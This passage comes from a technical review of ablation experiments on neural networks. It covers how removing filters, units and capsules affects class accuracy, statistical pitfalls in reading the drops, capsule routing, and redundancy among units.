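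They also checked which properties of a filter predict the damage from removing it. Removing more selective filters did less damage to overall accuracy, as the earlier result had found, but more damage to the worst-hit class. The sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights predicted both kinds of damage, which may be why people who prune networks find it useful.

Two members of the original team replied within months in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018). The paper called the link between selectivity and the largest class drop significant but relatively weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. It noted that some highly selective filters were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Selectivity makes a filter more likely to matter for some class, but an experimenter cannot assume that the network relies on a filter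 because it is selective. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.22, because the largest class drop is a noisy measure and noise weakens correlations.

### Why selective filters look unimportant overall

Part of the negative relationship between a filter's selectivity and the effect of removing it arises because overall accuracy is an average over hundreds of classes. In a network with ReLU, a filter with a selectivity of exactly 1 outputs 0 on every image outside its preferred class. Setting it to zero doesn't change the network's output on those images, so it can reduce accuracy only on the preferred class. This lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points in ImageNet and 0.27 in Places. A filter that detects edges responds to images of every class, so removing it can reduce accuracy on all of them.

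Using zero as the replacement value affects the results in the same direction. Most selective filters are already close to zero on most images, but a filter that is active on nearly every image resembles the always-on unit described earlier, so part of the drop from removing it may come from the choice of zero.

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so removing a perfectly selective filter could lower accuracy by up to 10 points. Averaging alone is therefore a weaker explanation for the correlation of −0.428. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) proposed that mixing layers creates a negative relationship between selectivity and importance. They trained networks of ordinary neurons, without filters, on three image datasets and averaged the results over 35 or 50 networks for each set-up. When they ranked all of a network's neurons together,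 selectivity and mutual information were poor guides to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. When they ranked the neurons within each layer, the informative and selective ones generally mattered more.

An example with six units shows how this can happen.

| Layer | Selectivity | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Late | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, removing more selective units always causes larger drops. Across all six units, the rank correlation is −0.54, because units in the later layer are more selective and removing them does less damage. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. In the 2018 experiments, too, selectivity rose with depth and removing units from early layers did more harm.

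Mixing layers cannot fully explain the negative correlation in convolutional networks. Morcos and colleagues had also calculated the correlation layer by layer, and it was still negative in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues got less clear results in networks that used it. The positive relationship within layers may therefore hold only for some kinds of network.

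*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) later found that the effect of removing class-selective filters from ResNet-50 depends on where they are in the network. The study divided the network into four successive modules and, within each, compared removing the most selective filters first with removing filters in random order. Removing the selective filters did less damage than removing random ones in the first three modules, but more in the last. This makes sense if the early layers extract features that many classes share, while the last layers supply evidence for one class over another. It also fits the work of Zhou and colleagues, whose clearest examples come from the last convolutional layer.

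Ranadive and colleagues also removed filters at different stages of training. In the early and middle parts of the network, removing selective filters did more damage during the first few passes through the training images than later, most clearly in the third module. They suggest that the selective filters in those parts of a finished network are left over from this early phase. Discouraging selectivity after that phase had little effect on final accuracy. If they are right, a filter can be strongly selective for one class because it was useful early in training, which is another reason not to infer from a filter's selectivity that the finished network relies on it.

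Selective units are not always the more important ones in late layers, though. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed neurons from a layer that comes after the filters in two types of network. Removing a selective neuron slightly improved performance, while removing unselective ones lowered it significantly. This comes closer than a correlation to showing that selective neurons harm performance. But the researchers warned against concluding that these neurons were useless, because networks with both kinds performed better.

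### Classes that improve

Removals regularly raise the accuracy of some classes. Meyes and colleagues found this throughout their digit classifier, where the largest gain was the 5.7 points for the digit 5 mentioned earlier. They also tested VGG-19, a convolutional network with 16 layers of filters, trained on ImageNet. They removed 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the filters from one layer at a time, choosing groups with similar weights. Most classes lost accuracy, but some gained. The gains were larger when they removed fewer filters, and in layers that mattered little overall. They hoped that carefully chosen removals might one day raise a network's accuracy above the level it had reached in training.

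*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that processes sound. Switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz improved the network's recognition of country and pop. The paper suggests that the network had misclassified some country and pop recordings because it relied too heavily on those neurons.

Gains of this kind may only reflect the network choosing a class more often. A classifier has to assign every image to some class, so when a removal weakens the evidence for one class, the network assigns some images to another class instead. That class's accuracy rises because some of those images belong to it, but the network may also be choosing it more often for images that don't.

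Suppose an intact network classifies 92% of fives and 1% of other digits as "5", and removing filters raises those rates to 98% and 9%. Accuracy on fives rises by 6 points, but accuracy at telling fives from other digits, with the two groups weighted equally, falls from 95.5% to 94.5%. A network so damaged that it labels every image "5" would score 100% on fives.

Bau and colleagues avoided this problem with their two-way test, which counts both sides equally, so a network that gives one answer to everything scores only 50%. They too found that removing the least important filters could improve the score for a single class, and on their test this cannot come merely from giving that answer more often. The 5.7-point gain in the digit classifier could be a real improvement or a shift towards answering "5". Removing that neuron lowered the network's overall score by 25.4 points, so many images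 must have received a new answer, and a shift seems quite likely.

A shift in which labels the network tends to output can also make the damage from removing a filter look larger than it is. If a network without its bed filter starts to label youth hostels "dormitory", accuracy on youth hostels falls and accuracy on dormitories may rise. An experimenter can't tell from accuracy by class alone whether the network no longer detects beds or has become more likely to output one of two similar labels.

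### How large a drop can arise by chance

The largest class drop usually overstates the true drop, because it is the largest of hundreds of measurements, each noisy because it uses a limited set of photographs.

Removing a filter changes the answers to some borderline images, for the worse or for the better. Suppose that, in every class, a removal turns 2% of right answers wrong and 2% of wrong answers right, with both percentages counted out of all the images in the class. The true drop is zero everywhere. But a class with only 50 test images may happen to include four that get worse and none that get better, which looks like a drop of 8 points. For *n* images and a rate *f* in each direction, the standard deviation of the measured drop, its typical distance from the true value, is

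√(2*f*/*n*)

With *f* = 0.02 and 50 images, this is 2.8 points. On average, the largest of 1,000 independent values that follow a bell curve is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 365 is about 2.9 above. The table applies this to the two collections that Zhou and colleagues used. The calculation is a check on their method and does not appear in their paper.

| Collection | Test images per class | Classes | Standard deviation of one class's drop | Expected largest drop |
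|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50 | 1,000 | 2.8 points | about 9 points |
| Places | 200 | 365 | 1.4 points | about 4 points |

The ImageNet figure is a little low because accuracy on a class of 50 images can fall only in steps of 2 points. Counting whole images gives a figure of about 10 points. The 2% rate is an assumption, but experimenters can easily replace it with a measured rate by counting how many answers change in each direction.

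The most striking drops on Places are too large to be due to chance. A loss of 23 points for youth hostels means that 46 more of the 200 photographs were misclassified, and removing the waterfall filter led to 100 more errors in its class. AlexNet has 256 filters in its last convolutional layer, which makes 93,440 pairs of a filter and a class, but even the largest chance drop among that many pairs would be only about 6 or 7 points. On ImageNet, by contrast, removing a filter with no special role would produce a largest class drop of about 10 points.

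Chance affects the largest gain in the same way. Zhou and colleagues noted that the classes that improved had no meaningful connection with the removed filter, while the classes that suffered matched it very well. We would expect this pattern if the losses were real and many of the small gains were due to chance. The gains in VGG-19 deserve similar caution, because Meyes and colleagues also had 50 test images per class and saw the most improvement where removals did little damage. The gain for the digit 5 is too large to dismiss as chance, since the MNIST test set has roughly 1,000 images of each digit.

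Chance can affect the results of removing five or ten filters chosen for a class more than the results of removing a single filter. Zhou and colleagues describe only one set of held-out images, so they appear to have chosen the filters and measured the damage on the same photographs. At a rate of 2%, the most damaging of 256 filters with no special role would still seem to lower a class's accuracy by about 4 points. If the effects add up, removing five such filters would lower it by 20 points and removing ten by 40, not far from the reported 28 and over 40. Comparing the result with random sets does not remove this problem, because nobody searched for the most damaging random set.

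A remedy is to split the test images of every class into two halves, using one half to find the worst-hit class or the most damaging filters and the other to measure the drop. If the drop on the first half was due to chance, the expected drop on the second is zero. The measurement is less precise because it uses only half the images. At the same rate of 2%, the standard deviation rises to 2 points for a class with 100 images and to 4 points for a class with 25. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the lost precision.

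Bau and colleagues had already run a very similar test, ranking filters on the training images and testing the removals on new ones. Removing the four most important filters for ski resorts lowered the two-way score for that class from 81.4% to 64.0%. When they removed the 20 most important filters for each of the 365 classes in turn, the average score fell to 53.0%, almost the 50% that guessing would give. This average includes every class, so it doesn't reflect a selection of the worst results. Removing the 20 most important filters for ski resorts lowered overall accuracy only from 53.3% to 52.6%. These results are the best evidence that small groups of filters can matter greatly for one class and little for the rest.

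Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that, for single filters too, which class is hurt most is not just chance. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which class each filter's removal would hurt most, using only properties of the filter such as its selectivity for each class. They fitted it to the filters of three copies of AlexNet, trained from different starting weights, and tested it on two other copies. Its predictions were correct about 39% of the time, compared with 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. Some classes may be easy to damage whichever filter is removed, and a model could beat chance by predicting those, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

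In the other experiment, they removed random mixtures of filters. They treated the outputs of a layer as coordinates, rotated the axes at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated everything back, which removes a little of every filter. These removals were tested on the same images and the same number of classes, so chance also affects their largest class drop. Removing single filters produced larger class drops than removing mixtures. This is good evidence that class-specific information is partly aligned with individual filters, provided that both kinds of removal change a similar number of answers.

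How much removing a filter lowers accuracy on individual classes depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the largest drops in class accuracy became much smaller for filters in that layer but grew for filters in the layer before it. Overall accuracy was 2% lower with dropout. Batch normalisation also reduced the drops, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues' earlier finding that it lowers selectivity.

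### Newer vision networks

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar tests to vision transformers, usually removing pieces larger than one filter. These models cut an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces sets of connected units that respond to a particular visual concept. In transformer-based classifiers, removing these sets lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81. AlexNet showed a similar contrast between chosen and random filters.

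*Head Pursuit* (2025) describes a comparable experiment on models that handle both text and images. In a version of LLaVA-NeXT with 13 billion weights, altering 16 selected attention heads cut accuracy on MNIST to 26% of its original value. Altering 16 random heads from the same layers had no effect, which suggests that the drop came from the specific heads selected and not from the layers they were in. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs, altering the selected heads cut accuracy only to 78% of its original value.

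Random units are still a lenient comparison. A random unit may be nearly inactive, so removing it barely disturbs the network, while the chosen units may be the most active in their layer. Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a stricter comparison in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They removed whole blocks, each a layer that mixes information between patches, by replacing the block's output with its mean. This changes the values passed to later layers in each channel (the counterpart of a feature map). As a control, they kept the intact output and added the same changes with the channels shuffled. This disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed. Subtracting the control's damage from the damage of the real removal measures how much the block's content mattered.

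The experiment used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and compared each removal with its control on the same images. In the smallest version of MambaVision, a network that combines attention with layers that scan the patches in sequence, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average. The shuffled control lowered it by almost exactly as much. Averaged over the blocks, the difference was between −0.044 and +0.016 points, with 90% confidence. In two networks that use only attention, the content of some blocks clearly mattered. The real removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its control in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T.

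So a drop of a few tenths of a point may show only that the network is sensitive to any disturbance at that place. The networks also differ less than they seem to, because if removing a block lowers accuracy by only 0.34 points, the block's content can make little difference. In Kousar and Zia's accuracy measurements, content accounted for about the same share of the damage in MambaVision as in Swin-T, but a far smaller share than in DeiT-Small.

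Kousar and Zia averaged their results over all 1,000 classes, as Morcos and colleagues did in 2018. A block could be essential for recognizing a few kinds of image, yet removing it would barely change the average. With 50 validation images per class, even the accuracy drops for every class would be too noisy to identify the classes that depend on a block without splitting the images or collecting more.

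## Removing capsules from capsule networks

When an experimenter removes a filter, the connections between the remaining filters and the next layer keep their strengths. When an experimenter removes a capsule, routing runs again and can change how much the remaining capsules contribute. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from both the loss of the removed capsule's information and a change in how the network uses the remaining capsules.

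### How routing works

In the network of Sabour and colleagues, let u_i be the output vector of primary capsule *i* and v_j the output vector of class capsule *j*. Routing connects them in five steps:

```
vote           û_ij = W_ij u_i
coupling       c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik)
weighted sum   s_j  = Σ_i c_ij û_ij
squashing      v_j  = |s_j|² / (1 + |s_j|²) × s_j / |s_j|
agreement      b_ij ← b_ij + û_ij · v_j
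```

A vote is the primary capsule's prediction of the class capsule's vector, and W_ij is a matrix learned in training. The coupling c_ij is the vote's weight. It depends on a running score b_ij, which starts at 0 for every image. The last step raises the score if the vote and the class vector are long and point the same way. The network then repeats from the second step with the new scores, for three rounds in all.

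In the first round every score is 0, so with ten classes every coupling is 0.1, whatever the image. A network that stops after this round has fixed couplings. Sabour and colleagues trained one, and its test error on MNIST was 0.29%, compared with 0.25% for a network with three rounds. On images of two overlapping digits the difference was much larger, with 7.5% error for one round and 5.2% for three. Repeated routing seems to matter most when the network has to assign strokes to different digits, which ordinary MNIST images never require.

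The sum in the coupling formula is over the class capsules, so each primary capsule divides a total weight of 1 among the classes. Removing one primary capsule therefore does not transfer its weight to the others. It affects their couplings only through the class vectors. If v_j changes, its agreement with every remaining vote changes too, which changes the couplings in the next round.

Setting a capsule's output to the zero vector removes the capsule from the sum of votes. Each vote is the output multiplied by a matrix, with no constant added, so all the capsule's votes become zero.

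### Three capsules and two classes

Suppose a network has three primary capsules, P, Q and R, and two classes, A and B. To keep the arithmetic short, each vote here is a single number instead of a vector, so its length is its absolute value.

| Capsule | Vote for A | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first round, all couplings are 0.5. The sum for A is 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 2, and the sum for B is 0.5 × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25. Squashing turns these into 0.80 and 0.61. Q's score for A rises by 2 × 0.80 = 1.60 and its score for B by 2 × 0.61 = 1.22, so its coupling to A rises to 0.59. By the third round, that coupling is 0.74, and the network outputs A.

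Without P, the first sum for A is 1, while the sum for B is still 1.25. Squashing gives 0.50 and 0.61, so Q now agrees more with B than with A. Although Q's votes have not changed, its coupling to A falls to 0.45 in the second round and 0.34 in the third, so most of its weight moves to class B.

An experimenter could also remove P while keeping the couplings fixed at their values from the intact network. The table compares the three cases after the third round.

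| Case | Q's coupling to A | R's coupling to B | Length of A | Length of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.41 | A |
| P removed, routing runs again | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.73 | B |
| P removed, couplings frozen | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.41 | A |

Removing P leaves the answer intact in one version and reverses it in the other. With frozen couplings, the experiment measures what P's votes added under the original routing. When routing runs again, it measures how the network would behave without P, including the loss of Q's support for A. Both measurements are reasonable, but a report of the drop should state which one was used.

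Here rerouting makes the damage worse. With real vectors, rerouting could also reduce it, for instance if the removed capsule had been pulling a class vector away from the direction of the other votes.

### Keeping 35 filters and 10 capsules

Tawalbeh and Oramas looked for small sets of filters and capsules that could be enough for a trained network to classify images. They ranked filters by the average value of their feature maps and kept the highest. They increased the number kept step by step, measured accuracy on validation images, and chose the smallest number that gave the best accuracy. On MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, this came to 35 filters and 10 primary capsules.

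They used couplings to choose the capsules in two ways. The forward path takes a capsule's couplings to all the classes, discards those of 0.4 or less and keeps the ten highest. The backward path runs the whole network to classify the image, then keeps the ten capsules with the highest couplings to the predicted class. They applied both methods to the 2017 design and to a successor that uses EM routing, which treats routing as a clustering problem and represents presence with a separate value instead of the vector's length. Besides digits, they used CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of face photographs that the network classifies as male or female.

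The table gives accuracy on test images, in per cent.

| Routing | Images | All units | Forward path | Backward path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic (2017) | MNIST | 99.1 | 95.1 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic (2017) | SVHN | 91.0 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| Dynamic (2017) | CelebA | 92.0 | 86.2 | 80.6 |
| Dynamic (2017) | CIFAR-10 | 84.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| EM | MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| EM | SVHN | 80.0 | 78.9 | 78.7 |
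| EM | CelebA | 85.7 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| EM | CIFAR-10 | 72.2 | 65.0 | 71.2 |

Tawalbeh and Oramas describe their work as measuring the drop when relevant filters and capsules are removed, but in their experiments they kept the relevant units and suppressed the others. Their results show that a few units are nearly enough for MNIST. They did not test removing those units and keeping the rest, so the results don't show whether the network needs them. They also give no score for ten capsules picked at random, which would show how much the ranking contributed.

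A few capsules can be enough for a correct classification partly because the network picks the class with the longest vector, however short that vector is. Suppose suppressing most of the capsules shrinks the correct class's vector from 0.9 to 0.10 and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.05. The network still picks the correct class. A keep-only score based on accuracy can stay high even when the network's internal signals have nearly vanished.

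The backward path is partly circular because the intact network's answer determines which capsules stay. If that answer is "7", keeping the capsules most strongly coupled to "7" should make the same answer more likely the second time. Some of the backward path's accuracy may therefore come from the intact network, which classified the image using all its units.

Yet the backward path did worse than the forward path in six of the eight rows. On MNIST the gap is 16.6 points, and it presumably comes from the choice of capsules, because both paths keep the same number of filters, chosen in the same way. Tawalbeh and Oramas report that very few classes suffered a significant drop when they used the complete path, and for MNIST they name the digit 4. But only about a tenth of the test images are fours, so errors on that digit can account for at most about 10 points of the backward path's 20.6-point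 drop.

Coupling is an imperfect measure of a capsule's contribution because it is a share and ignores the length of the vote. In the intact three-capsule network, R has a coupling of 0.64 to class B and Q has a coupling of 0.26. But R contributes 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 to the sum for B, while Q contributes 0.26 × 2 = 0.52. Ranking by coupling would keep R and discard Q. Coupling multiplied by the length of the vote would be a better measure. This weakness affects both paths, though, so it does not explain why one did so much worse.

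### The CIFAR-10 result

The dynamic-routing figures for CIFAR-10 are hard to believe. Out of 10,000 test images, the intact network misclassified 1,570 and the backward path about 10, so at least 1,560 images must have changed from wrong to right. For each of them, the backward path would have started from a wrong prediction, kept the ten capsules most strongly coupled to that class, and then predicted the right one.

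The figure looks even stranger beside results from other networks. *OrthCaps* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 95.1% for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and 68.7% for the 2017 capsule design. Even the intact network's 84.3% is high for this design, although Tawalbeh and Oramas enlarged the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which may have helped.

Tawalbeh and Oramas point out the rise but do not explain it. The most likely cause seems to be an error in the evaluation. The true label may have influenced which capsules were chosen. They also listed the top capsules for each class, and if they tested each class's images with that class's list, the choice of list would have revealed the true label. This is a guess, and it would not explain why the backward path did so badly on MNIST. Their code is public, so others could check.

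Until someone does, the CIFAR-10 rise is poor evidence that removing capsules improves a network. It also casts some doubt on the other dynamic-routing figures, which came from the same procedure. A label leak would have made those too high as well, and keeping only ten capsules might hurt performance more than the table suggests.

### Ten of what?

It is also unclear whether the ten capsules are types or single capsules, since Tawalbeh and Oramas count each of the 32 types as one capsule. If they kept ten types, at 36 positions each, they kept 360 of the layer's 1,152 single capsules, or 31%. If they kept ten single capsules, they kept less than 1%, and 95.1% would be a remarkable score.

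The second reading is more likely. Couplings belong to single capsules, so ranking by coupling naturally selects single capsules. Another experiment used the top 200 units of the same layer, which would be impossible if the layer had only 32.

Another of their findings is only interesting if the units are single capsules. They compared the top ten units for different digits and found that digits that look alike share more of them. The digits 1 and 7 share four, 3 and 5 share three, and 0 and 9 share one. Two sets of ten drawn at random from 32 units would share 10 × 10 / 32 = 3.1 on average, so sharing four would not be unusual. If the sets were drawn from 1,152 capsules, they would share 0.09 on average, and even one shared capsule would be notable.

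### Removing 95% of the primary capsules

*PrunedCaps* (Sharifi, Shiri and Baniasadi, 2025) reports removing 95% of the primary capsules without losing accuracy, a result often quoted as a sign of how dispensable capsules are. The experiment predates the paper, as Sharifi's 2021 master's thesis, *Improving Capsule Networks using Zero-skipping and Pruning*, has a chapter with the same title that reports the same method.

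The method ranks every single capsule by an estimate of how much the loss would change if its output became zero:

change in loss ≈ |gradient × output|

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the output changes, so multiplying it by the output gives a straight-line estimate of the effect of setting the output to zero. The estimate takes little extra computation because training already computes the gradients. It is less reliable for large outputs because the loss does not change linearly over that distance.

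Sharifi and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had 1,152 capsules and 99.47% accuracy. They removed the 100 lowest-ranked capsules at a time until 1,100 were gone, and then ten at a time. Accuracy on MNIST began to fall only when five capsules were left. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes in the same format, it began to fall at 52, when about 95% of the capsules were gone. With 52 capsules, the network ran 9.9 times as fast.

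After every removal, however, Sharifi and colleagues trained the network further before measuring it, settling on 50 passes through the training images each time. By the time 1,100 capsules were gone, the network could have had 550 extra passes to adapt. The result therefore shows that a network with 52 capsules can learn the task. They don't report a performance drop in the sense used here, because they give the best accuracy the network reached after retraining, not its accuracy straight after a removal. Sahu and Altahhan (2024), in *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning*, also rebuilt and retrained their network after pruning it.

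Some of the removals would probably have been harmless without any retraining, because removing a capsule whose output is nearly always zero changes almost nothing. In earlier work, Sharifi and colleagues found that more than half of the values in the primary capsules were zero or close to it.

Other capsules are near-duplicates because of the network's layout. Each primary capsule takes its input from a 17 × 17 pixel window, since it applies a 9 × 9 filter to maps that come from 9 × 9 filters. Its neighbour of the same type uses the same weights on a window two pixels further along, so the two windows share 15 of their 17 columns. Geng and colleagues found that in 48.2% of all pairs of primary capsules, the two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.65, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

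Networks trained on harder images tolerated less removal. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks start with 2,048 capsules because their images are larger. Sharifi and colleagues report a loss of 1.85 points on SVHN after removing 1,500 capsules, but a caption in the same paper describes a tiny drop after removing 2,000, so the exact limit is uncertain. They attribute the lower tolerance to the images' complexity, which seems reasonable, though image size and the number of capsules also changed.

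### Do capsules represent parts?

Sabour and colleagues wanted capsules to form a parse tree, a diagram of which parts make up which wholes. Each active capsule would stand for one object or part, and routing would connect it to the capsule for the larger object it belongs to. A capsule for a loop might connect to the capsule for the digit 9 in one image and the capsule for the digit 6 in another.

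Tawalbeh and Oramas concluded that capsule networks may not encode parts and wholes as clearly as researchers often claim. This conclusion is not based on the accuracy figures, since a keep-only score shows how many capsules are enough but not what they respond to. For example, ten capsules that give 95% accuracy could represent ten strokes or ten rough outlines of whole digits.

Their doubts come from two other measurements. In one, they changed the 16 numbers in a class capsule one at a time and looked at the digit the decoder drew from each altered vector. They varied each number across the range the network produces, up to about 0.55 in either direction on MNIST, whereas Sabour and colleagues had stopped at 0.25. Changing a single number often changed both the rotation and the thickness of the digit. But Sabour and colleagues had already reported that some of the numbers combine several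 properties, so the two groups disagree about degree. The measurement also concerns how the network describes a whole digit, and provides little evidence about parts.

The other measurement tests more directly whether capsules represent parts. Tawalbeh and Oramas passed on the output of one primary capsule at a time and calculated which pixels most affected the prediction. They did the same for the class capsule and treated its most influential pixels as the region of the whole object. If a primary capsule represents part of the object, most of its influence should fall inside that region. On MNIST with dynamic routing, 31% of it did when they drew the region generously, and 3% when they drew it strictly. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 73% and 5%. Combining 200 capsules did not raise the scores on MNIST and lowered them on CIFAR-10.

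These low scores may reflect the maps more than the capsules. The maps consist of scattered pixels, and Tawalbeh and Oramas acknowledge that overlap measures favour smooth, continuous areas. Two scattered maps of the same stroke could easily fail to overlap. Tawalbeh and Oramas also passed on one capsule with all the others silenced, which never happens when the network is used normally.

### Routing and the parse tree

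In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested the parse-tree idea without removing anything. They trained 121 versions of the capsule network, many deeper than the original. Their main example has 16 capsules in each of four layers, followed by ten class capsules. They trained it ten times on MNIST digits placed at random positions on a larger background.

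If a capsule's length signals that a part is present, rotating a digit should change only the capsules' directions, not their lengths. But the correlation between the lengths for original and transformed images fell as the transformations grew stronger, in every intermediate layer. In the 2017 network, a shifted digit could activate the same type of capsule at another position, as the designers intended. That cannot explain the drop here, because each primary capsule in these networks covers the whole image.

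The primary capsules were also active on every image, with an average length of 0.95. A capsule that is always on cannot indicate whether its part is present in a given image. Zero is meant to be a capsule's null value, but in these networks the next layer never receives a zero from a primary capsule. Removing a capsule by setting it to zero is therefore like zeroing the always-on unit in the earlier example, and some of the damage may come from the zero itself.

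This finding may not carry over to the 2017 network, where Sharifi and colleagues saw many values near zero. Mitterreiter and colleagues used 16 primary capsules instead of 1,152, and a different squashing function. The original function shrinks a raw length of 0.1 to 0.01, while theirs shrinks it only to 0.095, so weak capsules keep more of their length.

The opposite was true in the deeper layers. On average, 56% of the capsules in the third layer and 63% in the fourth were dead, meaning that their output stayed close to zero for all images. A dead capsule tends to stay dead because training corrects its matrix in proportion to its output, and its output in proportion to its matrix, so once both are tiny neither can grow. Removing such a capsule doesn't hurt the network's performance, so an experimenter who finds that half a layer is dispensable should check for dead capsules before looking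 for another explanation.

Mitterreiter and colleagues also measured how much routing varies between images. For each capsule, they took the standard deviation of its couplings across images and divided it by the value for ideal routing, in which the capsule sends everything to one target for each image and uses all *n* targets equally often across images. That value is √((1 − 1/*n*)/*n*), or 0.3 for ten targets. In the second and third layers, a capsule effectively switched between fewer than two targets (1.72 and 1.79). They concluded that the routes were almost fixed and could not describe the variety of parts in different images.

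The last routing step, into the class capsules, was more flexible, with 3.78 effective targets out of ten. The 2017 network has only this step, so the strongest evidence for fixed routes comes from layers it does not have. But even in the last step, routing was well short of the ideal. Mitterreiter and colleagues also found that networks with equal, unchanging couplings classified images more accurately than those with routing.

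Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, reached what looks like the opposite result on the 2017 design: nearly every image had its own pattern of routes. They took the couplings between all the primary capsules and the predicted class, rounded them to a few levels, and treated the whole list of rounded values as one pattern. They then calculated the entropy of the patterns within each class:

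H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the share of images with a given pattern. If all images of a digit have the same pattern, H is 0. If each of 1,000 images has its own, H is about 10 bits. After one pass through the training images, the MNIST network had an accuracy of 97.53% and an entropy of 1.83 bits. After 190 passes it had reached 99.55% and 9.41 bits. The 10,000 test images produced 8,147 different patterns.

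Routes can be almost fixed and still form thousands of patterns, because two patterns count as different if even one of the 1,152 values differs. If each value has a 99% chance of matching between two images, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them match is about 1 in 100,000. So high entropy may come from many tiny fluctuations. High entropy makes the routes hard to read as a parse tree, but it does not prove that the network combines parts differently in every image.

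When Renzulli and colleagues pruned 85.5% of the parameters during training, accuracy stayed at 99.56% while entropy fell from 9.53 to 4.16 bits and the number of patterns for the digit 9 fell from 957 to 9. They interpret this as a sign of a stronger parse tree, but some of the fall in entropy may follow from the equations. If pruning sets all of a capsule's matrices to zero, its votes are zero and its couplings stay at 0.1 for every image, which removes variation without organising anything. Entropy was also low after the first training pass, because routing had not yet learned to tell the classes apart.

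They trained these networks without the decoder. With the decoder, as in the original design, pruning hardly changed the entropy. Because they pruned the networks during training, the result does not show how removing capsules would affect the routes of a finished network.

### What easy removal says about parts

Capsules can represent parts even if a network can manage without 95% of them, because not every capsule has to be indispensable. Several capsules may represent the same stroke. A stroke in the top left corner of an image involves only the capsules that cover that corner, so most of the others are idle for that image. The ten digits may also differ in so few strokes that a handful of part detectors can tell them apart.

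Capsules that do not represent parts at all could be just as easy to remove. The window of a primary capsule near the centre covers 289 of the 400 pixels in the 20 × 20 box that holds an MNIST digit. The layout allows such a capsule to learn a rough outline of most of the digit, and a few capsules like that could also classify MNIST well.

To tell these accounts apart, an experimenter would have to check which digits lose accuracy. Suppose one type of capsule seems to respond to closed loops. Removing it at all 36 positions should lower accuracy on 0, 6, 8 and 9 but barely affect 1 and 7. This pattern should be clearer than when a random type with similar activity is removed. Images of overlapping digits would be a better test than ordinary MNIST, because the network has to assign each loop to the right digit. Running the removal once with the couplings frozen and once with them recomputed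 would show whether the damage came from the lost loop information or from the rerouting of other capsules. Neither Tawalbeh and Oramas nor Sharifi and colleagues report such a test.

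## Redundancy and distributed coding

As the either-or network at the start showed, a unit is not necessarily idle just because removing it doesn't reduce performance. It is also possible to overcount. Two units that each cause a large drop when removed may perform a single function between them, and adding their drops would count that function twice.

Suppose two units, A and B, matter for a two-way decision. The network classifies 90% of images correctly with both units and 50% with neither. The table shows three ways the units could work together.

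| Units left in place | Either suffices | Both needed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A only | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B only | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If either unit suffices, removing A costs 0 points, removing B costs 0 points and removing both costs 40. If both are needed, each single removal costs 40 points, and so does the joint removal. If they are independent, each costs 20 and the pair costs 40. The joint drop is the same in all three columns, so it takes the single and joint removals together to identify the arrangement. The interaction term combines them:

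interaction(A, B) = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

Suppose removing two units together lowers a network's score by 40 points. Subtracting the drops from removing each unit alone gives +40 if either unit suffices, −40 if both are needed and 0 if they are independent. A positive value means each unit compensates for the loss of the other, while a negative value means removing one already disrupts what the other contributes. Writing the formula with scores instead of drops reverses the signs, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.

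Zhou and colleagues remove filters greedily, choosing each one with the earlier ones already gone, so their method can detect some backups. But a greedy search has no basis for choosing the first filter if removing any single filter doesn't reduce performance.

### Causes that removal misses

When either of two causes would have been enough to produce an effect, philosophers call the effect overdetermined. Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment, and each would have broken it alone. The simplest counterfactual account of causation counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it, so on this account neither stone broke the window. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments on neural networks have adopted this account and its flaw. As a result, removing units one at a time will miss causes that have a backup,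 however many images the experimenter uses.

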